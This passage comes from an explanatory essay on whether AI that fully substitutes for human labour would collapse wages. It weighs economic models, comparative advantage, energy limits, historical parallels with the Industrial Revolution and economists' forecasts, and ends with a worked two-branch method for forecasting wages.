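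The labour share therefore falls towards zero as computing grows, but this could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. At the lowest brain estimate, the world's computers match 100,000 people, and their power would have to grow 80,000-fold to match 8 billion. The comparison may overstate the computing needed, since a machine does not have to imitate a whole brain to do someone's job.

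Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before such AI. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AI and went on producing as before, they could earn their old wages there. In competitive markets, employers outside the zone would therefore have to pay them at least as much.

This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's because the two start from different places. Restrepo compares full substitution with an economy that has no computing and no other capital. In the table, he is comparing the wage of 100 at the end with the wage of 100 at the start. Workers today are somewhere in between, and they earn more because machines already do other tasks and make human work scarce. If they moved to Restrepo's zone, they would need tractors and buildings, and would have to pay for them. His argument rules out a wage below what people could produce unaided, but someone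 who now earns several times that could still lose most of their wage.

How suddenly pay falls depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually, and workers move to their remaining tasks as pay adjusts. If computing power is plentiful and only the software is lacking, a worker's pay can drop at once when a program can do the last of her tasks.

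### Comparative advantage

Some people think, based on Ricardo's own theory of trade, that workers would be protected. Even someone who is worse at everything than her trading partner can gain by specialising in what she is least bad at, because her partner's time is valuable. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by the economists Benzell and Fradkin, describes a version in which AI systems are to people as people are to ants. Even these systems might gain from trading with people, because their time would have other uses.

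Suppose a machine can write 1,000 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook ten meals. The person should cook, since an hour of her cooking saves six minutes of machine time and an hour of her writing saves under four seconds. But if the machine rents for £5 an hour, those six minutes are worth 50p, so nobody will pay her more than 50p an hour. She can still do useful work because she has a comparative advantage in cooking, but this does not guarantee a wage she can live on. Horses also had a comparative advantage, but their work became worth less than the cost of feeding them.

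Restrepo adds that the theory does not require both sides to specialise. When one trading partner is much larger, it produces both goods, and its costs set the price. Firms can keep building computers, so machines would become the larger partner. If firms left a bottleneck task to a fixed number of people, that task would hold back everything else, and firms would have a growing reason to automate it.

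### Would people still pay for people?

Ricardo began his list of ways workers could gain from machinery with greater demand for menial servants. The modern version of this argument is that customers will always want human nurses, priests or musicians. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society keeps for people "nostalgic", and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even after machines can do all the work.

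The best argument that wages could survive full substitution is that the machines' owners might spend some of their income on services they would accept only from a person. In the last row of the table, the owners receive 99,900 for every worker. If they spent 1 per cent of that on such services, each worker would receive about 1,000, ten times the wage of 100.

Restrepo doubts that many customers would insist on human services. He imagines an AI therapist that knows you perfectly and never gets tired, and a system that diagnoses sick children using vast amounts of computing. He asks whether parents would refuse its help because it lacked the human touch. If enough computing can make up for the missing human touch, people will switch to machines when human services cost more than a certain price, and that price limits how high wages can rise. Korinek and Suh accept that a nostalgic job might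 not last, since people might come to think it wrong to keep human judges if machines were much fairer.

Rich people might go on paying for human company or service as a mark of status, but what gives people status can change. Lochiel had a use for 800 men because having many followers brought him rank and safety, but later landlords dismissed such people when wealth served them better. The argument that people would still pay for human work is stronger for services where a person is part of what the customer wants, as at a wedding or a chess match.

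### Cheaper goods and better technology

Brynjolfsson and McAfee, quoted in Law & Liberty, warn that if a machine can do an hour of someone's work for a dollar, that person must accept a dollar an hour or find another way to make a living.

How bad this would be for workers depends on what their pay could buy. In Restrepo's model, if better software halves the computing needed for every task, a worker's pay still buys the same goods, because each unit of computing produces twice as much. She loses if the cost of doing her job by machine falls faster than the prices of the things she buys. Suppose the cost of doing an accountant's work by machine falls from £30,000 a year to £3,000, and her pay falls with it. If the prices she pays also fall by nine-tenths, she is no worse off. If they only halve, she can buy a fifth of what she could before.

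Wages could also rise after full substitution if technology made both people and machines more productive. In the table, doubling the productivity of both would raise the final wage from 100 to 200. Returning from 100 to the peak of 682 would take about 97 years if productivity grew by 2 per cent a year, or 20 years at 10 per cent. Korinek and Suh show that automated research could make growth accelerate without limit, while Restrepo expects growth to depend on how fast computing grows. Either way, workers benefit only from discoveries they can use themselves, and a better chip design doesn't increase a cook's output.

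### Land and electricity

Firms can build more computers but not more land. When Korinek and Suh add a scarce factor like land to their model and give it a tenth of national income, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the return on capital after twenty-five, even on the "business as usual" path, where some tasks always need people. After that, by their formulas, if machines and workers combined increase tenfold, with machines making up nearly all of the increase, the wage falls by about a fifth and income from land grows to eight times its earlier level.

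Restrepo accepts that scarce resources weaken his argument, because people in a zone without AI would have to compete for them with the rest of the economy. But he argues that AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and that wages and income from scarce resources, combined, would still rise. That is reassuring for landowners, but tenants could still be worse off.

Like the horses in Senior's exception, data centres consume something households need, in this case electricity. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the International Energy Agency projected that their use would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. The world generates roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, so data centres' use would rise from about 1.6 per cent of today's supply to a little over 3 per cent.

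Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, while Senior's horses ate almost a third of what the farm produced, so data centres are not yet a comparable threat to households' supply. Electricity prices could still rise where many data centres are close together, because they can use a large share of that region's supply.

Replacing all human workers with machines could require far more power than data centres are projected to use. Suppose a machine that does one person's work draws one kilowatt continuously, or 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year. Replacing 3.5 billion workers would take about 31,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much electricity as the world generates now. The 1,000 terawatt-hours projected for data centres in 2030 would run about 114 million such machines, even if data centres did nothing else. Each machine might need much more or less than a kilowatt, but at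 this scale competition for energy would matter unless supply grew with demand.

Expensive electricity would help workers in one way. At 10p a kilowatt-hour, the power for this machine would cost £876 a year. If the price of electricity doubled, employers could pay a person £876 a year more before the machine became cheaper. But workers would also pay more for heating and for everything made with electricity.

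### People who own no machines

Who gained would depend largely on who owned the machines. In the table, each machine earns about 13 when machines can do 82 per cent of tasks, and 100 when they can do them all. A worker who owned seven machines would gain slightly, because the extra income from them would outweigh the fall in her wage. The average is ten machines per worker, so anyone with less than about two-thirds of that would lose. Since wealth is very unevenly distributed, most people could easily lose.

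Taxing the machines' owners could make up the workers' loss. To bring every worker's income back to 682, a government would have to take 58 per cent of the machines' earnings if there were ten machines per worker, 6 per cent if there were 99, and 0.6 per cent if there were 999. The early period would be the most difficult, because there would be least to share and a heavy tax might slow the investment that would later allow a lower tax.

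Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and distributing the proceeds. Leontief preferred shorter working hours and income transfers. He warned against raising hourly pay to make up for the shorter hours, because employers would then replace workers with machines sooner. Korinek and Suh consider slowing automation instead. They find that this could keep wages growing, but the lost output is small at first and eventually reaches almost everything the economy could have produced.

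All of these remedies require political power, and full substitution would remove one source of it. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but in the world he describes "we would not be missed", so a strike would threaten nobody. British wages began to rise decades before most men could vote, because employers needed workers. If labour were no longer scarce, people without property would have to rely on votes to secure an income. They would be better placed to win it while employers still needed their work.

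## How much can this history tell a forecaster?

Nobody knows whether machines will ever be able to do all human work, so a forecaster has to decide how far to trust a record in which machines did only part of it. Optimists and pessimists both appeal to that record, but they usually leave out the premise that most needs defending, which is that AI will affect workers as earlier machines did.

### The argument from false alarms

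The optimists' argument has three premises: that people have often feared machines would cause lasting mass unemployment, that those fears have always proved wrong, and that AI resembles earlier machines in whatever way made the fears wrong. If all three are true, the present fear is probably wrong too.

The first premise is broadly true. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) begins with writers such as Thomas Mortimer, who hoped in 1772 never to see a sawmill because it would take work from thousands. In 1935 the labour economist Ewan Clague expected machines to displace people faster than industry could reabsorb them. In 1995 Jeremy Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's prediction that within thirty years (a period that ended in 2025) 2 per cent of the world's workers might be enough to produce everything people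 wanted.

However, these writers made different claims. James Steuart, writing in 1767, expected unemployment only if a machine arrived very suddenly. Mokyr and colleagues call Ricardo "terribly wrong" about the demand for labour, but Ricardo argued only that machinery could reduce it, and he expected later savings to make up the loss. Anyone who counts every writer's worry as a false alarm will overstate how many predictions have failed.

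The second premise holds for the economy as a whole, but not for every group. The number of Britons in work grew from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026). The Economist also writes that new technology has never spread fast enough to leave large numbers of people unemployed for a long time, but that claim is hard to reconcile with Schneider's findings on hand spinners. Mokyr and colleagues, writing before Schneider's study, thought large-scale technological unemployment had not occurred, though they accepted that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect higher productivity.

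The third premise matters most for AI. Mokyr and colleagues explain that early machines replaced strength and dexterity but could not read, compare or make decisions. Mechanisation therefore left people plenty to do and created work for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products later created whole industries. This explains well why the old fears proved wrong, but AI can already read, compare and make some decisions.

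Mokyr and colleagues found it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different for large parts of the labour market. They still thought permanent mass unemployment very unlikely, because comparative advantage would leave most people with useful work and new products would bring new occupations. But neither would protect wages if machines could fully replace human labour, because comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage people can live on, and machines could do the new jobs too.

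Counting past false alarms cannot tell a forecaster whether the next alarm will be right. Under Laplace's rule of succession, something that has failed to happen in *n* trials has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next, so six false alarms would give the next alarm a one in eight chance of being right. But the rule applies only if every trial tests the same thing, and all the past alarms concerned machines that did part of the work. Those alarms would have been false whether full automation would destroy most jobs or none, so they are evidence only about partial automation.

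The Economist makes a better version of the argument, based on speed. It cites the economist Robert Gordon, who found that output per person in the world's leading economy has never grown by more than about 2.5 per cent a year since 1300. If technology raises output slowly, it should also destroy jobs slowly. Tractors, for example, took generations to empty American farms. Faster change need not hurt workers either. In the mid-twentieth century, jobs at times moved between American industries or occupations more than twice as fast as they do now, and people remember the period for its rising wages.

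But slow national growth does not prevent sudden losses in one trade. On Crafts's figures, British output per worker rose by only 14 per cent between 1770 and 1800, while machines cut the labour needed to spin cotton by more than 99 per cent. Gordon's ceiling also describes the effects of partial automation so far, so it cannot show that full substitution would be equally slow.

### The argument from Engels' pause

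The pessimists argue that machines made British wages lag behind output for decades and that AI will do the same. Historians dispute how large the lag was and whether labour's share of income fell. They also point to other causes of the lag, including war, bad harvests and population growth. The Economist blames "politicians, not machines", partly because tariffs made food expensive. That conclusion is too strong, since Irwin and Chepeliev estimated that repealing the Corn Laws made food only about 1 per cent cheaper.

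Machinery is only part of Allen's explanation, which also requires a fast-growing population and a shortage of capital. Rich countries now have slow-growing or shrinking workforces, and technology companies are investing heavily in AI. If AI holds wages down, it may do so for different reasons and for a different length of time.

Both arguments generalise from one well-studied country in one period. Britain industrialised first, fought France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815 and sold much of its cloth abroad. The United States had a different experience. Mokyr and colleagues cite research that found real wages there generally rose between 1820 and 1860, although artisans in the Midwest lost a little. Because the pattern differed between two countries in the same decades, it is weak evidence about what will happen two centuries later.

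### Is AI moving faster?

The hours needed to spin 100 pounds of cotton fell about 170-fold between 1760 and 1795, or 1.16-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard AI test (a benchmark) has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a 170-fold fall takes two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites estimates of about 3-fold to 24-fold for individual mathematics tests. Even a 3-fold annual fall is far faster than the 1.16-fold fall in spinning hours.

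| What changed | Period | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Labour needed to spin cotton | 1760–95 | Fell 1.16-fold |
| Cost of a given AI benchmark score | Recent years | Fell 5- to 13-fold |
| Number of power looms in Britain | 1813–33 | Rose 1.2-fold |
| Share of US work hours using generative AI | 2024–30 (forecast) | Rises 1.2-fold |

The first two rows measure different things. The spinning figure measures human work, so a 170-fold fall means the same yarn takes 1/170 as many hours to spin. The AI figure is the price of passing a test. If the price of an AI-written report falls from £1 to 8p but someone still spends an hour checking it, the report needs as much human work as before.

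Price cuts also matter less once AI is cheap. Suppose a person charges £20 for a report and AI charges £1, so the customer saves £19 by switching. A 13-fold cut in AI's price raises that saving only to £19.92, which gives the customer hardly any more reason to switch.

High test scores do not show that AI can do a whole job either. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two that led its index of AI capabilities. But AI can reduce the need for staff without matching any one employee. Jason Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about 35. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he argues that about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did. He treats what the council should do in future as a separate question.

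Workers lose their jobs when employers adopt a machine, which can be long after someone invents it. James Watt improved the steam engine between the 1760s and the 1780s, but in 1830 Britain's steam engines supplied only about 160,000 horsepower, roughly as much as 1,000 modern cars. Power looms were profitable by 1803, yet Britain had only 2,400 of them in 1813.

Economists expect generative AI to spread about as fast as power looms did. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, whose median forecast was that the share of American work hours involving generative AI would rise from 3.35 per cent in 2024 to 10.1 per cent in 2030. That is about 1.2-fold a year, the same rate as the looms. If AI progress is rapid, they expect 24.2 per cent by 2030, or 1.4-fold a year. These forecasts may be too low, because an office can start using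 software without building a mill. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, expects AI to affect productivity sooner than steam or electricity did, but thinks its full effect will take time because it depends partly on how firms organise work.

### How economists use the history

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal interviewed Korinek, Autor and Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, for a debate called *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* (2026). The three economists use the past in different ways. The Industrial Revolution eventually rewarded workers, but Korinek does not expect artificial general intelligence to do the same, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Autor takes a mechanism from history, the creation of new work that needs scarce expertise. Knowable Magazine describes a related hope among economists that AI could bring back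 middle-skill jobs lost to computers.

Gimbel is more concerned with the transition than with the long-run outcome. In Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, she says the pressing question about the shock is "how painful is it going to be?" Frey is also concerned with the transition when he uses Engels' pause as a warning. Casselman (2026), in *Para entender como a IA vai transformar o trabalho*, a New York Times article published in Portuguese, reports that economists hope earlier disruptions, from the Industrial Revolution to the Great Depression, can help society prepare.

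The history of the spinners, weavers and bootmakers is more useful for preparing for AI's effects on jobs than for predicting them. It gives no indication of how capable AI will become, but it does show that people suffer most when their work disappears quickly and they cannot move to where the new jobs are.

### What forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues ran their survey between October 2025 and February 2026. They described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do nearly all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39, 47 and 14 per cent. The table shows their median forecasts for the United States in 2050.

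| Per cent | 2025–26 | 2050, all things considered | 2050, slow AI progress | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults working or looking for work | 62 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 55 |
| Unemployment rate | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Labour share | 55.5 | 50 | 52 | 45 |

Employment would fall by more than the small rise in unemployment suggests, because many people would leave the labour force. The first two rows together imply that about 56 per cent of adults would have jobs under slow progress and 52 per cent under rapid progress, a loss of about one job in twelve. AI experts were more pessimistic about rapid progress, forecasting 8 per cent unemployment and a labour share of 40 per cent.

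The economists were also much less certain than these medians suggest. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full forecasts for the rapid scenario, they found a 14 per cent chance that fewer than 45 per cent of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050. Knowing how capable AI will be would remove little of the uncertainty. About 95 per cent of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 was within scenarios rather than between them, mostly because individual economists were unsure.

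The rapid scenario covers most tasks, which is short of full substitution, and the instructions included a reminder that regulation and other obstacles could delay adoption. The probabilities may also be out of date. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 can do half of all freelance software jobs that take a day. By December 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks of that length, so AI was ahead of the slow path at least in programming.

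Other forecasts range widely. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects American employment to grow by 3 per cent between 2024 and 2034. In 2025 Amodei suggested that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within five years. Leading economists polled that year by the Clark Center mostly said they were uncertain how much AI would affect growth or unemployment over the next decade.

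Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI within a few years. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Both have seen unreleased systems, so their views are worth taking seriously, but their company also benefits from excitement about AI. Neither is forecasting full substitution, which would also require machines that can do physical work and cost less than people.

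### A forecast with two branches

A forecaster can keep the historical record in its proper place by treating full substitution and partial automation separately. Let *p* be the probability that full substitution has arrived by a chosen date. Then

chance of an outcome = *p* × (its chance under full substitution) + (1 − *p*) × (its chance under partial automation)

The nineteenth-century record helps only with the last term. Estimates for full substitution have to come from economic theory and from judgements about politics.

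The economists' survey shows that this kind of averaging can work. Weighting their labour-share forecasts for 2050 by the probabilities of the three scenarios gives 0.39 × 52 + 0.47 × 50 + 0.14 × 45, or about 50 per cent, which matches the forecast they gave directly.

Suppose someone wants to forecast how the typical American worker's real wage in 2046 will compare with that in 2026. She gives a 50 per cent chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2040. If they can, she gives a 60 per cent chance that they will be cheap and common enough by 2046 to affect most people's pay. Multiplying these gives a *p* of 30 per cent. All the numbers in this example, including those in the table, are invented to show the method.

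| Real wage in 2046 | Full substitution (30%) | Partial automation (70%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower than in 2026 | 70% | 10% | 28% |
| Up to 5% higher | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| More than 5% higher | 20% | 60% | 48% |

Crafts's wage figures, which cover five twenty-year spans between 1770 and 1860, are a starting point for the partial-automation column. The real consumption wage did not fall in any span, and it rose by less than 5 per cent in only one, from 1800 to 1820. Five overlapping spans from one country are limited evidence, so the table gives bad outcomes more weight than a simple count would. For full substitution, the 70 per cent reflects Korinek and Suh's finding that wages could collapse. The other 30 per cent allows for faster productivity growth and for customers who still want human service.

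The result depends heavily on *p*. The chance of a lower wage would be 16 per cent if *p* were 10 per cent, and 46 per cent if *p* were 60 per cent. The reading of history matters less. Doubling the chance of a wage fall under partial automation, from 10 to 20 per cent, raises the overall chance only from 28 to 35 per cent. For a forecast of wages in 2028, *p* would be much smaller, and the forecast should rest almost entirely on history.

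Filling the partial-automation column with a general forecast that already allows for full substitution would count the same risk twice.

### What should change the forecast?

The Carnegie Endowment reduces the jobs debate to the questions of when AI will do many work tasks reliably and how strongly and quickly the economy will create new jobs. The first few signs below are mainly about *p*, and the rest are about how workers fare while automation is partial.

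| Sign | Direction |
|---|---|
| AI does whole jobs to an employee's standard | Raises *p* |
| Robots do unfamiliar physical work as cheaply as people | Raises *p* |
| AI takes over most new tasks soon after they appear | Raises *p*; fewer lasting new jobs |
| Progress in AI capabilities slows sharply | Lowers *p* for early dates |
| AI use passes 10% of work hours well before 2030 | Faster change, with less time to adjust |
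| Many industries lose jobs at once | Worse for workers, who have fewer places to go |
| US output per person grows by more than 2.5% a year while real wages stall and profits jump | Worse for workers |
| Firms that use AI heavily hire more beginners | Better for workers |

The best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. A return to the slower rate would be a reason to forecast a later date for full substitution, though a high score would not show that AI could do a whole job.

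The Economist suggests watching the next recession, because almost all the routine jobs that America has lost disappeared during downturns. Job losses in a recession would not be enough to blame AI, since demand can fall for other reasons. If sales then recovered and employers rehired in most occupations but not in those exposed to AI, that would be better evidence of lasting displacement.

Rising average wages should lower *p* very little. In Korinek and Suh's example, the wage rises almost sevenfold before it collapses, and the number of American horses was still growing in 1900. The pay of people whose whole job AI can already do is more informative. If their pay starts to fall towards the cost of running the software, they are competing directly with machines.
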